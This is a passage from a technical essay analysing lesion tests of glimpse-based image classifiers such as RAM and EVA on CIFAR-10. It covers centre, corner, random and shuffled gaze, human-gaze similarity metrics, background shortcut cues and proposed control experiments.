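When Pan and colleagues varied EVA's starting point, starting at the centre kept the scanpaths within a small area but lowered accuracy only slightly. An off-centre start may help because it gives EVA a view it would not otherwise have chosen, and its gaze still reaches the object afterwards. The test can't confirm this explanation because coverage and starting position changed together, and Pan and colleagues present their plots as a diagnostic summary, not a statistical result. The test does suggest that EVA's large loss under centre-fixed gaze comes mainly from staying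 in the middle, since starting there has little effect on accuracy.

### The always-centre path as a baseline for human gaze

Researchers also use centre-fixed gaze as a baseline for judging how closely a scanpath resembles a person's. They compare a path that repeats the centre twelve times with recordings of human eye movements, without running the classifier.

The baseline is necessary because people also favour the centre. Hassler and colleagues cite Tatler's *The central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2007) as evidence that this bias persists across images and tasks. The subject's position in the image explains part of it, but viewers also seem to use the centre as a convenient place to begin. *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2016) describes four experiments that varied where people's gaze started and delayed their first eye movement. People usually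 looked towards the centre first, but less so after a delay.

Always guessing the centre of the image can therefore look like a good model of human attention. *Quantifying the relative influence of photographer bias and viewing strategy* (Borji, Sihite and Itti, 2011) compared 30 models that predict which parts of a scene attract the eye. Using the same central blob for every image beat many of them.

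For CIFAR-10, the human recordings come from Gaze-CIFAR-10, which Li, Xue and Su (2025), in *Gaze-Guided Learning*, collected from 20 people wearing a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker. The original pictures are too small for reliable eye tracking, so they used a neural network to enlarge them from 32 by 32 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and showed each one for five seconds. People therefore saw finer detail than the models do, some of it filled in by the enlarging network. Pan and colleagues reduced each recording to twelve fixations and compared paths on 9,116 test images with four measures:

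- **Dynamic time warping (DTW)** pairs up the fixations of two paths in order, allowing one path to run ahead of the other, and adds up the distances between the pairs. Lower is better.
- **ScanMatch** divides the image into regions, writes each path as a string of region labels and scores how well the strings align. Identical paths score 1.
- **Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS)** makes a map of where one party looked, rescales it to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and averages its values at the other party's fixations. Zero is chance level.
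- **AUC**, the area under the curve, measures how well such a map separates fixated places from other places. Chance is 0.5.

The table combines their baselines with the scores that Pan and colleagues give for the four glimpse models in the EVA paper.

| Path compared with human gaze | DTW | ScanMatch | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same human path | 0.003 | 1.000 | 6.052 | 0.995 |
| Always centre | 702 | 0.300 | 1.145 | 0.652 |
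| Always corner | 2,024 | 0.013 | −0.053 | 0.541 |
| RAM | 1,174 | 0.258 | 0.377 | 0.684 |
| DRAM | 837 | 0.302 | 0.665 | 0.679 |
| MRAM | 945 | 0.263 | 0.315 | 0.674 |
| EVA | 856 | 0.316 | 0.481 | 0.692 |

The always-centre path beats all four models on DTW and NSS. DRAM and EVA barely beat it on ScanMatch, and AUC is the only metric on which every model scores above it. Even Gazeformer, a model trained on human gaze, has a DTW of 669, only slightly better than the centre path's, and an NSS of 0.757, which is lower than the centre path's.

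When one path never moves, the DTW score doesn't depend on the order of the human fixations, which is odd for a measure meant to compare sequences. The best pairing uses each human fixation once, so the score is the sum of their distances from the fixed point. The ratio of the corner-fixed score to the centre-fixed score is therefore a rough measure of how central human gaze is. It would be exactly 2 if fixations were spread evenly over a square image, and it is about 2.9 in Gaze-CIFAR-10.

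A model's gaze can become more human-like while its accuracy falls. Forcing EVA to stare at the centre improves its DTW from 856 to 702 but lowers its accuracy by 22.2 points. RAM's DTW improves from 1,174 to 702, while its accuracy falls by 16.5 points. The always-centre path's human-likeness score therefore can't be inferred from its lesion score, or vice versa.

### A score that corrects for the centre

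Pan and colleagues propose the Gaze Consistency Score (GCS) to give models credit only for what the centre can't explain. It first puts each measure on a scale where the always-corner path scores 0 and the human path scores 1. For DTW, written $D$, and for each of the other three measures, written $M$:

$$\tilde D = \frac{D_{\text{corner}} - D}{D_{\text{corner}} - D_{\text{human}}}, \qquad \tilde M = \frac{M - M_{\text{corner}}}{M_{\text{human}} - M_{\text{corner}}}$$

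On this scale the always-centre path scores 0.65 for DTW, 0.29 for ScanMatch, 0.20 for NSS and 0.24 for AUC. The GCS subtracts these values from the model's, averages the four differences and adds a term for similarity of movement:

$$\mathrm{GCS} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\big(\tilde m - \tilde m_{\text{centre}}\big) + \lambda\, e^{-d/\tau}$$

Here $m$ runs over the four measures, and $d$ is the distance between the model's gaze movements and a person's. Pan and colleagues calculate $d$ from several statistics, such as total path length, average jump size and how much of the image the gaze visits. For each statistic, they divide the gap between model and human by the human value, and $d$ is the root mean square of these ratios. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the movement term shrinks as $d$ grows. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the movement term can add at most 0.1.

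Without the small movement term, EVA's GCS would be negative. Applying the formula to the table gives EVA an average difference of about −0.02 across the four measures, slightly worse than the always-centre path, while its published GCS is +0.064. The published numbers are not fully consistent. MRAM's GCS of 0.057 would require a movement term of about 0.12, which is more than the formula allows, so the two papers may have used slightly different reference values. Pan and colleagues report that changing $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 does not alter the overall pattern across settings, but this doesn't establish that any setting beats the centre without the movement term.

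The upper reference is also unrealistic. It compares each human path with itself, giving a score that no model or other person could match. A fairer ceiling would be the typical agreement between two people looking at the same picture. Without it, we can't tell from the scores whether a person's gaze is closer to another person's than to the always-centre path.

Pan and colleagues used the score to compare versions of MRAM with twelve fovea sizes and three kinds of peripheral view. The most accurate version, with an 8-pixel fovea and no periphery, reached 65.31% accuracy but a GCS of only 0.006. Adding a moderate periphery to the same fovea gave the highest GCS, 0.029, and lowered accuracy to 58.50%. Even then, the model's gaze moved much less than people's, with an average path of 190.5 pixels against 429.9. The main comparison used one random seed, so the GCS gap of 0.023 may not hold after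 retraining. Pan and colleagues describe the best setting as a hypothesis to test further.

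## Corner-fixed gaze: missing the object and reading the background

Fixing the gaze on a corner moves the crop away from the object and also removes most of the network's input. When a crop is centred on a corner, only a quarter of it lies inside the picture. The code fills the other three quarters with padding, usually zeros, which appear as black or, if the pixel values were rescaled, as an average grey. Pan and colleagues describe the lesion as a test of systematic spatial misalignment with the object, so the loss of input is a side effect.

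Their description of the test names the top right corner, but not the exact coordinates or the padding value. With an 8-pixel fovea and a 16-pixel periphery on a 32-pixel image, a few pixels make a large difference:

| Fixation | Fovea pixels inside the image | Periphery pixels inside the image | Share of the image in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (0, 0) | 64 of 64 | 256 of 256 | 25% |
| Exact corner (1, −1) | 16 of 64 | 64 of 256 | 6% |
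| 4 pixels inward (0.75, −0.75) | 64 of 64 | 144 of 256 | 14% |
| 8 pixels inward (0.5, −0.5) | 64 of 64 | 256 of 256 | 25% |

If Pan and colleagues used the exact corner, their models received a quarter as much of the image as under centre-fixed gaze. The gap between the two scores would then reflect both where the crop was and how little of the image it contained. Training probably included some padding, because the periphery contains some whenever the fixation is more than halfway from the centre to an edge. Crops that were three quarters padding were probably much rarer, and the classifier may handle them badly for that reason alone.

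### What a low or high score shows

RAM, DRAM and MRAM score between 11% and 14% under corner-fixed gaze, and EVA scores 19.6%, so all four need input from elsewhere in the image to perform normally. Of the images EVA gets right with its own gaze, it also gets at most a quarter (19.6 / 79.8) right from the top right corner. The overlap could be zero, because the two accuracies add up to only 99.4%.

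All four classifiers still score above the 10% chance level. Even DRAM's 11.6% is more than five standard errors (0.3 points each) above chance, so each classifier can extract some information about the label from the corner.

It doesn't take much information to reach EVA's score. CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes and six animal classes. Suppose a classifier could tell from the corner only whether a picture showed a vehicle or an animal, and always answered "ship" for vehicles and "frog" for animals. It would get every ship and frog right and score 20%.

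The information may not come from the background either. Objects in CIFAR-10 fill much of the frame, so the top right corner sometimes contains part of a truck or a horse. Results for each class would hint at which source EVA uses. If its correct answers were mostly airplanes and ships, that would suggest it uses the sky, while a high score on trucks would suggest that the object itself reached the corner.

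### Why the score cannot settle shortcut dependence

A model can depend heavily on a shortcut and still score near chance when its gaze is fixed on a corner, because the cue may lie on or beside the object. For example, water around the hull is a good clue that an object is a ship, but it is usually in the lower part of the picture. A model that relied only on the water could fail with its gaze fixed at the top right, and its low score would look like evidence that it recognised the objects themselves.

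An above-chance score doesn't show that the model depends on the background, since it may use the background only when it has nothing better. In an example from Pan and colleagues, EVA's first glimpses of an airplane contain mostly background, and it predicts "ship". Later glimpses include the fuselage and a wing, and the prediction changes to "airplane" and stays there. The background probably influenced the early answer, but the object's shape overrode it.

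In an intermediate case, blue in the corner might narrow the choice to "ship" or "airplane", but the classifier would need details of the object to distinguish them. Its score from the corner alone would then be modest, even though the blue contributed to many correct answers under normal gaze.

### Backgrounds that predict the label

Well before the tests on EVA, researchers had shown that image borders can carry label information. Some cut a small, seemingly blank patch from each image in a dataset and trained an ordinary convolutional network on the patches alone. Dhar and Shamir (2021) applied this method to several standard benchmarks in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets for testing the efficacy of deep convolutional neural networks*. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes two of the results. On Yale Faces B,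 a set of face photographs, the network reached about 87.8% accuracy from 20-by-20-pixel patches in the top left corner, compared with 3.57% by chance. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, accuracy was about 30.75%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

The patches contained no part of any face, so the network must have used traces of how the photographs were made. Erukude and colleagues report that this bias is much stronger in datasets of photographs taken under controlled conditions than in those collected from the web, such as ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also consists of web images, so a classifier that sees only the corners is more likely to infer the label from sky or grass than from traces of the camera setup.

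They also describe a case where border cues could mislead doctors. Majeed and colleagues tested 12 established networks on chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 and used heat maps to find the regions that most influenced the predictions. The highlighted areas were often outside the lungs, sometimes outside the body, and some overlapped with text printed on the image. A corner-fixed test could detect such a cue, but only if it used the corner with the text.

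Natural photographs have informative backgrounds too. *Object recognition with and without objects* used the boxes drawn around objects in ImageNet to separate each picture into foreground and background. A network trained only on the backgrounds reached 14.4% accuracy on backgrounds from new images, where chance among 1,000 classes is 0.1%. *Noise or Signal* (2020) used ImageNet-9, a version with nine broad classes, and trained several models on pictures with the object removed. Every model scored around 40 to 50% on the original pictures, where chance is 11%.

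*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) shows that a CIFAR-10 classifier can need very few pixels. The method looks for a *sufficient input subset*, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the predicted probability of a class above a chosen threshold when all others are masked. Models made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked, even when people could find nothing meaningful in the visible pixels. About 51 pixels were left, fewer than the 64 available at the exact corner. The paper also reports that networks trained on such reduced images lost very little test accuracy.

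EVA's 19.6% doesn't contradict this. An algorithm picked the 51 pixels from anywhere in the image, based on their effect on a trained model's prediction. Their positions could themselves reveal something about the class, since the algorithm might leave a different pattern of pixels for a ship than for a frog. The corner is the same for every image, so its position can't reveal the label.

All these experiments show that a cue is available, but not that a model trained on whole images relies on it. To test reliance, *Noise or Signal* pastes objects onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another picture of the same class in one set of images, Mixed-Same, and from a random picture in the other, Mixed-Rand, where it carries no information about the label. The difference in accuracy between the two sets, the *BG-Gap*, measures how much the model depends on a matching background. Both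 sets involve cutting and pasting, so rough edges around the object should affect them about equally. The background did cause the models to make mistakes, especially when it belonged to the wrong class.

Reliance on the background may also vary from picture to picture. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) report in *Corner Cases* that the size and position of objects affect how much ImageNet models rely on misleading background features. An average over a dataset of large, central objects may therefore understate this reliance for small objects near the edge.

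### A stronger corner test

A better lesion would test all four corners and report each score separately. The top corners are more likely to contain sky and the bottom ones ground, road or water. If EVA scored 20% at the top and 35% at the bottom, the published test would have missed the more informative part of the border. The left and right corners should give similar results, so a large difference would suggest a quirk of the model or a marking in the dataset.

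Moving the fixation inward would separate the effect of looking in the wrong place from the effect of seeing less of the image. At (0.5, −0.5) the periphery fills the whole top right quarter of the image, the same area as under centre-fixed gaze, so any difference in accuracy cannot be due to how much of the image the network sees. But that quarter reaches the middle of the image and will usually include part of the object. The position (0.75, −0.75) is a reasonable compromise because it gives the network a full fovea and its periphery stops four pixels short of the middle in each direction.

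The experimenter could also check whether the cue comes through the fovea or the periphery. Pan and colleagues trained versions of MRAM with different peripheral views. Running the corner test on these versions would show whether a wider view gives the classifier more access to background cues, although the widest view may also take in the object.

#### Blank images and other padding

A blank-image control keeps the corner fixation and its coordinates but replaces every picture with the same uniform colour. The network receives identical input each time and always gives the same answer, so it must score exactly 10% on CIFAR-10. A higher score would mean that a fault in the code is leaking label information.

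The classes the network predicts help explain a score near chance. Suppose RAM predicts "frog" for every blank image and for 9,000 of the 10,000 real corners. Its score would then come mostly from a default prediction when the input is nearly empty. If its predictions for the real corners were spread across the classes, the network would be responding to the pixels but usually predicting the wrong class.

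A related problem is that the hard edge between the picture and the padding may interfere with the classifier. To test this, the experimenter could fill the area outside the picture with a mirror image of the nearby pixels instead of zeros. This removes the edge without adding new information about the picture, so if accuracy rises, the edge had been interfering.

#### A classifier trained on corners

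The frozen classifier may be unable to use all the information in the corner, so its score doesn't measure how much is there. A separate network, trained from scratch on corner crops and tested on new images, would give a better estimate. Dhar and Shamir's patch experiments are a precedent. If such a network scored 40% where RAM scored 12.8%, the corner would contain a lot of information that RAM could not use in the lesion test. If it scored only 20%, EVA would already be using almost everything this kind of network can learn from the corner.

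This experiment measures how accurately a network can classify the dataset's images from their corners. Even if a network trained on corners reached 40% accuracy, that would not show that RAM or EVA uses the same background cue when its own gaze lands on the object.

#### Changing the background under the model's own gaze

The most direct test leaves the gaze policy alone and changes the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), for example, describes control images made by cutting out the object and placing it on black, on white or on *1/f noise*, a random texture in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, as they are in natural photographs. Using several backgrounds helps distinguish the loss of a helpful cue from the harmful effect of one unnatural background. For a glimpse model, plain black may also look like padding.

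Swapping backgrounds, as in *Noise or Signal*, would show whether the model follows a cue that points to the wrong class. A new background changes the pixels around the object and may also draw a glimpse model's gaze elsewhere, and either effect can change the answer. To separate the two, the experimenter can put the same object in the same place in each Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pair, then record the scanpath on the first image and impose it on the second.

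Let $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{rand}}$ be the model's accuracies on the two sets with its own gaze, and $A_{\text{replay}}$ its accuracy on Mixed-Rand with the scanpaths from Mixed-Same. Then

$$A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{rand}} = (A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{replay}}) + (A_{\text{replay}} - A_{\text{rand}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the background pixels while keeping the same fixations, and the second is the effect of the change in gaze. For example, if accuracy were 70% on Mixed-Same, 58% with replayed gaze and 50% on Mixed-Rand, 12 points of the 20-point gap would come from the pixels and 8 from looking in worse places.

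Objects are hard to cut out of 32-pixel images, and CIFAR-10 does not supply their outlines, so the version of EVA trained on ImageNet-100 suits this test better. If that model scored well above chance from the corners but had almost no gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, it could use the background but would not depend on it. A large gap with corner scores near chance would suggest that it relied on background closer to the object.

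## Random gaze: does the learned choice of location matter?

Under random gaze, the network's own choices have no effect, but on a small image it still receives much of the content. In the CIFAR-10 comparison of RAM, DRAM, MRAM and EVA, an object that fills a quarter of the image gets three of the twelve random fixations on average. The chance that all twelve miss it is $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%, and many CIFAR-10 objects fill more than a quarter of the image. Random gaze is therefore a strong baseline, and a small drop in accuracy under it may only mean that the task leaves little room for a better choice of location.

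### How much of the image random glimpses cover

Suppose each glimpse covers a share $a$ of the image, and ignore what happens at the edges. A given pixel lies outside one random glimpse with probability $1 - a$. The draws are independent, so it lies outside all $T$ glimpses with probability $(1-a)^T$, and the expected coverage is

$$C = 1 - (1 - a)^T$$

When $a$ is 1/16 for the fovea and 1/4 for the periphery, twelve random glimpses cover about 54% of a CIFAR-10 image sharply and about 97% coarsely.

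Edges lower these figures, because a crop near the border lies partly outside the picture and fewer fixations can reach the pixels there. If fixations are uniform over the image and crops can extend past it, expected coverage falls to about 49% for the fovea and 90% for the periphery. Most of the uncovered area is near the border. A pixel in the middle has a 97% chance of falling within at least one periphery, but a pixel in the very corner has only a 54% chance. Random gaze therefore slightly favours the middle, even though the fixations are spread evenly.

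Coverage falls quickly as images get larger relative to the glimpse. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* describes a test with 48 by 48 pixel glimpses on photographs of two sizes. By the formula, ten random glimpses cover about 37% of a 224 by 224 image and 19% of a 288 by 384 one. On the larger images, accuracy dropped much more under random gaze than under gaze guided by the network's attention map.

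Random gaze would do even worse on the road scenes used to test AdaptiveNN, which are 960 by 1,280 pixels and contain small traffic signs. Five random glimpses of 96 by 96 pixels would cover less than 4% of such a scene and would usually miss the sign. But on CIFAR-10, a network can do well without a good gaze policy.

### Why coverage does not explain the four losses

All four models took twelve glimpses of the same sizes, so random gaze gave them the same expected coverage, but their losses ranged from 9.3 points for EVA to 23.8 for DRAM. Coverage also doesn't explain why RAM and DRAM scored slightly lower with random gaze than with centre-fixed gaze, which shows only a quarter of the image. EVA and MRAM scored higher with random gaze, by 12.9 and 4.6 points respectively.

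The models must therefore differ in how well they use scattered glimpses. The image encoder can't be the main reason, because DRAM had the same convolutional encoder as EVA and lost the most. MRAM and EVA, the two models with the smallest losses, both predict the class in a layer above the one that sets the gaze. The higher layer may be better at combining unrelated views, but four networks are too few to establish that.

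Differences in the classifiers' training may also explain the result. If DRAM kept to a small region on CIFAR-10, as it did on pictures of clothing, its classifier was trained on few glimpses from the rest of the image. EVA's variable spread probably gave its classifier more varied locations to train on. EVA's small loss under random gaze would then partly reflect that training, and would be weaker evidence of how well EVA chooses where to look.

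### Random and fixed scans as baselines

Researchers compared learned gaze with random gaze long before the tests on EVA, but many of these comparisons were not lesion tests. If the random-gaze classifier was trained separately on random glimpses, the experiment compares two complete models. It shows how much a learned policy can add to a system, but not how much one trained network depends on its policy.

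The oldest of these baselines is the one-glimpse version of RAM, which Mnih and colleagues trained separately on single random crops of handwritten digits. The two-glimpse version made far fewer errors, but it had both twice as much input and a learned second fixation. A fair baseline would have been a model trained with two random glimpses.

They also showed scanpaths on harder images, each with one digit at a random position among fragments of other digits. The paths avoided empty areas and explored the region around the digit. This is good evidence that the gaze depended on the image, but it doesn't measure how much that dependence improved accuracy.

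*Glance and Focus* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) made a fuller comparison. It tested the learned gaze of its model, GFNet, against random crops and against a fixed scan that starts at the centre and then visits the corners. GFNet first receives the whole 224 by 224 image shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels, called the glance. It then takes up to four full-resolution crops of 96 by 96 pixels, and makes a prediction after every input. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, after one to five inputs for versions built on ResNet-50.

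| Gaze policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no glance | 54.53 | 64.42 | 68.09 | 69.85 | 70.70 |
| Centre, then corners, no glance | 59.51 | 66.75 | 69.53 | 72.83 | 74.10 |
| Learned, starting with a centre crop | 59.14 | 66.70 | 70.91 | 73.71 | 74.70 |
| Glance, then random | 69.47 | 72.32 | 73.47 | 74.04 | 74.46 |
| Glance, then centre and corners | 69.06 | 72.94 | 73.88 | 74.47 | 75.12 |
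| Glance, then learned | 68.85 | 73.71 | 74.65 | 75.34 | 75.93 |

Wang and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the classifier for each policy, but the accuracies in the first column show that they did not use one frozen network throughout. In the last three rows, the first input is the same shrunken image regardless of policy, so a frozen network would have the same accuracy in all three. The scores are instead 69.47%, 69.06% and 68.85%, most likely because each network trained with its own policy.

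After five inputs without a glance, learned gaze beats random gaze by 4.0 points. The fixed scan beats random gaze by 3.4 points, so a policy that ignores the image can get most of the advantage. This is partly due to centre bias, as a single centre crop scores about five points more than a random one. The fixed scan also covers more of the image. Its centre and corner crops overlap very little and together cover 84%, while five random crops cover 64% by the formula and less once edges are included.

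Learned gaze beats the fixed scan by 0.6 points without the glance and 0.8 with it. With 50,000 test images, the standard error of each difference is nearly 0.3 points if the two runs are treated as independent, so these gaps are small but probably real. The glance shrinks learned gaze's advantage over random gaze from 4.0 points to 1.5, because a network that already has a coarse view of the whole picture loses less from a badly placed crop.

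In *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer*, Prisadnikov, Paudel and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer without labels on sequences of eight random glimpses, which gives random gaze an advantage when it is compared with learned gaze. They then froze the transformer and trained a gaze policy with a reward that increased with the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. On ImageNet, the model reached 75% accuracy with eight learned glimpses and 71.7% with eight random ones.

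This transformer was trained partly on random sequences, so the 3.3-point loss can't come from unfamiliar kinds of scanpath. That makes it better evidence for the value of the learned locations than a loss in a model whose classifier had trained only with its own gaze. But random gaze still retains about 96% of the above-chance accuracy. One likely reason is that each glimpse contains several patches around the same point, the largest as wide as the shorter side of the image, so even a poorly placed fixation gives the network a coarse view of much of the picture. Prisadnikov and colleagues acknowledge that standard classification limits how much a policy can gain by searching for the right place.

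### Better locations at equal coverage

A learned policy might beat random gaze simply because its glimpses overlap less. In *Saccader* (2019), Elsayed, Kornblith and Le tested this on ImageNet by comparing policies when their glimpses covered the same fraction of the image. Each glimpse was 77 by 77 pixels, about 12% of the image, and the model chose from 361 possible locations. They compared the learned policy with uniform random gaze, policies that chose the strongest edges, and one that chose the locations where the classifier responded most strongly to any class.

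Random and edge-based gaze did poorly with few glimpses. Gaze that followed the strongest responses did much better at first, but its glimpses clustered around a few features, so adding more improved accuracy slowly. The learned policy was the most accurate at equal coverage. With a larger classifier, the learned policy's six glimpses covered only 29% of the image, whereas six non-overlapping glimpses would have covered 70%.

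However, random gaze and the learned policy used slightly different classifiers. Random gaze used a base network that had trained by averaging its outputs over all locations. The learned policy used a version of that network that had trained further together with its gaze, so some of its advantage could come from the extra training. Random gaze and the strongest-response policy both used the base network, so comparing them avoids this problem.

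A second experiment in *Saccader* avoids the problem for the learned policy too. The experimenters blacked out the patches each policy had chosen and had a separate, ordinary network classify what was left of the image. Its accuracy fell most when the learned policy had chosen the patches. This network had not trained with any of the policies, so the result is good evidence that the learned locations contained more information about the class than the others.

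*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) also compares guided and random gaze with one frozen classifier. It uses DINO, a transformer that learned from images without labels, and reveals up to ten regions of an image one at a time. Guided gaze takes each new region from the strongest remaining point on DINO's attention map. These regions overlapped more than random ones and usually revealed less of the image, but gave higher accuracy. Random gaze eventually came close to that accuracy, but only after revealing substantially more of the image. The guidance has a large advantage over RAM or EVA because DINO computes its map from the entire image before the first glimpse.

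In a separate test in the same work, a ResNet-50 received a single small crop from each image. Centre crops gave higher accuracy than random crops or crops chosen by an older model of which parts of a scene stand out, but crops chosen from DINO's map gave the highest accuracy. Choosing locations based on the image therefore helps only if the policy chooses well. Guidance from DINO's first layer instead of its last gave lower accuracy than random gaze.

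The results for AdaptiveNN, a model from the same Tsinghua University group as GFNet, similarly show that a trained gaze policy can do little or no better than random gaze. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) reports that two ways of training the policy achieved no noteworthy gain over random gaze. One used the smooth cropping of spatial transformers, and the other used Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces a random choice with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through it. The model's own gaze policy, trained with reinforcement learning, was significantly more accurate than the best alternative in every setting, especially with few fixations.

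### What uniform random gaze changes

Even with a frozen classifier, a drop in accuracy under uniform random gaze has several possible causes. Random fixations do not depend on the image, but they also differ from the model's own fixations in where they fall on average, how far apart they are and how much their crops overlap.

The size of these changes depends on the model. On a 32-pixel image, a uniformly random point is about 12 pixels from the centre on average, and two such points are about 17 pixels apart. Two random 8-pixel foveas overlap 19% of the time. If a model normally makes small movements near the middle, random gaze gives it longer jumps, views farther from the centre and less overlap, but the steps change much less for a model that already jumps around the image. The two models could lose very different amounts of accuracy even if their policies were equally good at fitting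 the gaze to the image.

Two finer controls separate these changes. One draws random points from the model's *average fixation map*, which shows how often the model fixates each part of the frame across many images. The experimenter pools the model's fixations on a large set of images and draws each imposed fixation independently from the pool. If the model fixates mostly near the middle, most of the imposed fixations will fall there too. Using a separate pool for each step also preserves changes over time, such as a tendency to start at the centre and move outwards.

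The average map does not preserve the shape of a scanpath. Suppose a model looks only at the left side of half the images and only at the right side of the others. Independent draws from its map would make the gaze jump between sides within an image, which the model never does.

The other control imposes the complete scanpath that the model made on a different image. If $l_t^{(i)}$ is the model's own fixation on image $i$ at step $t$, the imposed one is

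$$\tilde l_t^{(i)} = l_t^{(\sigma(i))}$$

where $\sigma$ is a random permutation of the test images that leaves none in its original place. Each scanpath is used exactly once. Across the whole test set, the positions, step lengths, overlaps and order of the fixations are therefore identical to those under predicted gaze. The only thing missing is the fit between each scanpath and its image.

| Imposed gaze | Average position | Step length and overlap | Fit to the image |
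|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | changed | changed | removed |
| Random points from the average map | kept | changed | removed |
| Scanpath from another image | kept | kept | removed |

EVA's accuracy is 79.8% with predicted gaze and 70.5% with uniform random gaze. Suppose it were 78% with scanpaths from other images and 74% with points drawn from the average gaze map. Accuracy would then fall by 1.8 points without the fit to the image, another 4.0 without the shape of the path, and another 3.5 without the usual average position. EVA would have learned a good general way of scanning CIFAR-10 pictures but would gain little from adapting the scan to each one. If scanpaths from other images gave 71% instead, almost the entire loss would come from the missing fit. Pan and colleagues tested four gaze replacements, but neither of these controls was among them, so EVA's 9.3-point loss is compatible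 with both cases.

The choice of donor image matters too. With ten equally common classes, about one donor in ten belongs to the same class as the image that receives its scanpath. A scanpath made on one airplane image may suit another, because the wings and fuselage are often in similar places. The experimenter can run the test twice, once with donors from the same class and once with donors from other classes. If accuracy is high with same-class donors and much lower with the others, the gaze fits the typical layout of a class more than the details of a particular picture.

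Such a difference could also arise because the network receives the coordinates of each fixation as well as the pixels. A model that has tentatively classified a picture as "ship" might then move its gaze in a way typical of ships, and the coordinates could reinforce the first guess. To check this, the experimenter can train a small classifier to predict the label from the coordinates alone. If it scores well above 10% on new images, the scanpaths carry information about the class. Donors from other classes would then give the network misleading coordinates as well as badly placed crops.

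## Shuffled gaze: does the order of glimpses matter?

A shuffle keeps the model's own glimpses and changes only their order, but this also changes the movements between fixations. Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, worked out exactly how, in a study of classifiers that use recordings of human gaze. They proved that the average jump in a shuffled path has an expected length equal to the average distance between all pairs of fixations on it:

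$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left\|l_{\pi(t+1)}-l_{\pi(t)}\right\|\right]=\frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left\|l_i-l_j\right\|$$

A random order makes every pair of fixations equally likely to end up next to each other. Suppose a model scans along a straight line in twelve fixations, each one pixel from the last. Its average jump is one pixel before shuffling and about 4.3 pixels after. A model that already jumps around at random would show no such change. Because shuffling can lengthen the jumps between fixations, it might lower accuracy even if the original order carried no useful information.

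In research on saliency, which predicts the parts of a picture that attract the eye, "shuffled" usually refers to fixations taken from other images. The "shuffled AUC", for example, is a score that uses such fixations to correct for centre bias. A lesion test with them would remove the fit between gaze and image, which shuffled gaze as used here preserves. Usage varies even among models of human gaze. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026), for example, uses "shuffled" for the original fixations in random order.

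### A memory that holds one number

A very simple recurrent memory shows when order can matter. It holds a single number $h$, which starts at zero, and updates it with each glimpse $g_t$:

$$h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + g_t$$

After three glimpses, the memory holds

$$h_3 = w^2 g_1 + w\,g_2 + g_3$$

With $w = 1$, this is the sum of the glimpses, so their order doesn't matter. With $w = 0.5$, the memory halves at each step. If one of the three glimpses is worth 1 and the other two 0, the informative glimpse counts 1 when it comes last, 0.5 in the middle and 0.25 when it comes first. Over twelve steps, the first glimpse would count about 0.0005, and the last would have about as much weight as all the others together.

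Even when memory fades, shuffling causes a loss only if the model's own order is better than a random one. Suppose $w = 0.5$ and the gaze always reaches the informative spot on the last of three steps. Shuffling then lowers that glimpse's average weight from 1 to 0.58. But if the gaze reaches the spot equally often on the first, second and third steps, the average weight is 0.58 before and after shuffling. Some images gain and others lose, and total accuracy may barely change.

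In human gaze, the most useful fixations can come late. *GazeDPM* (2015) describes an object detector that uses people's fixations as additional input. The last seven fixations helped it more than the first seven, because people were searching for the object and were more likely to be looking at it by the end. A glimpse model that searches similarly and has a fading memory would lose accuracy if the experimenter moved its last glimpses to the start.

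Unlike the toy version, the memory Mnih and colleagues built for RAM resets negative values to zero, which makes order matter even without fading. With $w = 1$, a glimpse worth +1 followed by one worth −1 leaves the memory at 0. In the opposite order, the memory is reset to 0 after the −1, and the +1 then raises it to 1. RAM's design therefore doesn't guarantee its tiny loss under shuffling, which depends on the trained network and its scanpaths.

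### When the architecture fixes the result

Some glimpse models cannot lose anything. If a model processes each glimpse separately, averages the results and classifies the average, it computes

$$\hat y = f\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi(g_t)\right)$$

where $\phi$ turns one glimpse into features and $f$ turns the average into a class. The sum is the same in every order. Hassler and colleagues list two models that combine glimpses this way, Saccader and TNet. They point out that earlier glimpses in such a model cannot change how it absorbs later ones.

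Shuffling Saccader's glimpses would only test the experimenter's code, since any loss of accuracy beyond rounding error would indicate a bug. The order of its scanpath has little meaning anyway. To draw a scanpath, Pan and colleagues sorted the patches Saccader chose by score and called the result a "pseudo-scanpath".

A model that stores every glimpse separately can still depend on their order. Stock and Anderson (2023), in *Memory-Based Sequential Attention*, replaced RAM's recurrent layer with a transformer because recurrence can lose information as glimpses accumulate. Their model keeps all the glimpse features, but it adds a code to each one for its place in the sequence, which later layers can use. They also considered averaging the transformer's outputs over the sequence, but found this insufficient.

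At the other extreme, an architecture can make order matter even when the whole picture is visible. *RS-JEPA* (2026) describes a model for satellite images that reads patches one after another, using a recurrence whose coefficients depend on the current patch. Reading the same image along two different paths gives two different internal descriptions, which the method uses as two views of the image for training. No gaze policy chose either path, so sensitivity to order does not by itself show that a model has a gaze strategy.

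### What the four losses show

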